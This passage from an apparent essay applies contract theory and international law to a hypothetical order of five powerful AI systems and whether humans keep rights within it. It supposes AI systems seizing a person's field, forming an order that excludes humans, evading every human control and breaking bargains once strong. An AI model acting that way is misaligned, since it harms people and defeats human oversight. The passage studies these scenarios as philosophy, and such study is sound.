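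The five members have some reason to agree to protect weaker parties, because no AI system can count on staying strong. Newer systems will probably surpass them, and a rule that the strong owe the weak nothing would eventually apply to them as well. They could, however, limit that protection to weaker members. In 1839 the great powers guaranteed the neutrality of Belgium, which could not have defeated any of them, but Belgium was a member of their legal order, and the guarantee did nothing for the Congo, which was outside it.

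Other contract theories avoid Gauthier's conclusion by making the parties ignore their own strength. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their talents or their place in society. If the parties also did not know whether they were humans or AI systems, they would presumably protect both. But a strong AI system would have to be persuaded to reason this way, which would require it to believe already that humans count. Rawls therefore assumes that everyone has equal standing and works out what follows.

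### Would inherent standing make any difference?

Spain kept the lands that Vitoria thought the Indians owned, and Worcester stayed in prison after winning his case. One could therefore say that the source of a right hardly matters, and that people are safe only if someone can and will enforce their rights.

Suppose all five AI systems accept that Daniel has a right to his field that does not depend on them. The electricity system takes the field anyway, and the others do nothing because they need electricity. Daniel is no better off that evening than if he had never had the right.

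The right may still matter the next day. The freight system can object without showing that it has lost anything, and the electricity system cannot answer that Daniel is nobody's client. Similarly, The Gambia could sue Myanmar although none of the victims was Gambian. If the members later set up a court, Daniel has a claim to bring to it, and the electricity system has to justify what it did. Under Oppenheim's rules, he would have to persuade the members to create a new right, which might not cover a field he had already lost.

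Humans currently control enforcement, since they run the courts and can switch off a data centre. Chesterman describes several ways states could use this power. For example, they could reserve legal personality for human beings and their institutions, or let AI systems act on behalf of humans but never in their own name. Either rule would prevent AI systems from lawfully forming an order that left humans out. But Chesterman warns that a system far more intelligent than any human might evade every such control.

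Humans who expected to lose control might do better to make a bargain while they were still strong, as Salib and Goldstein propose. The difficulty would then be getting AI systems to keep it once they no longer had to. The United States made hundreds of treaties with Indian nations, many of them when it feared these nations or needed them as allies, and later broke a large number of those treaties.
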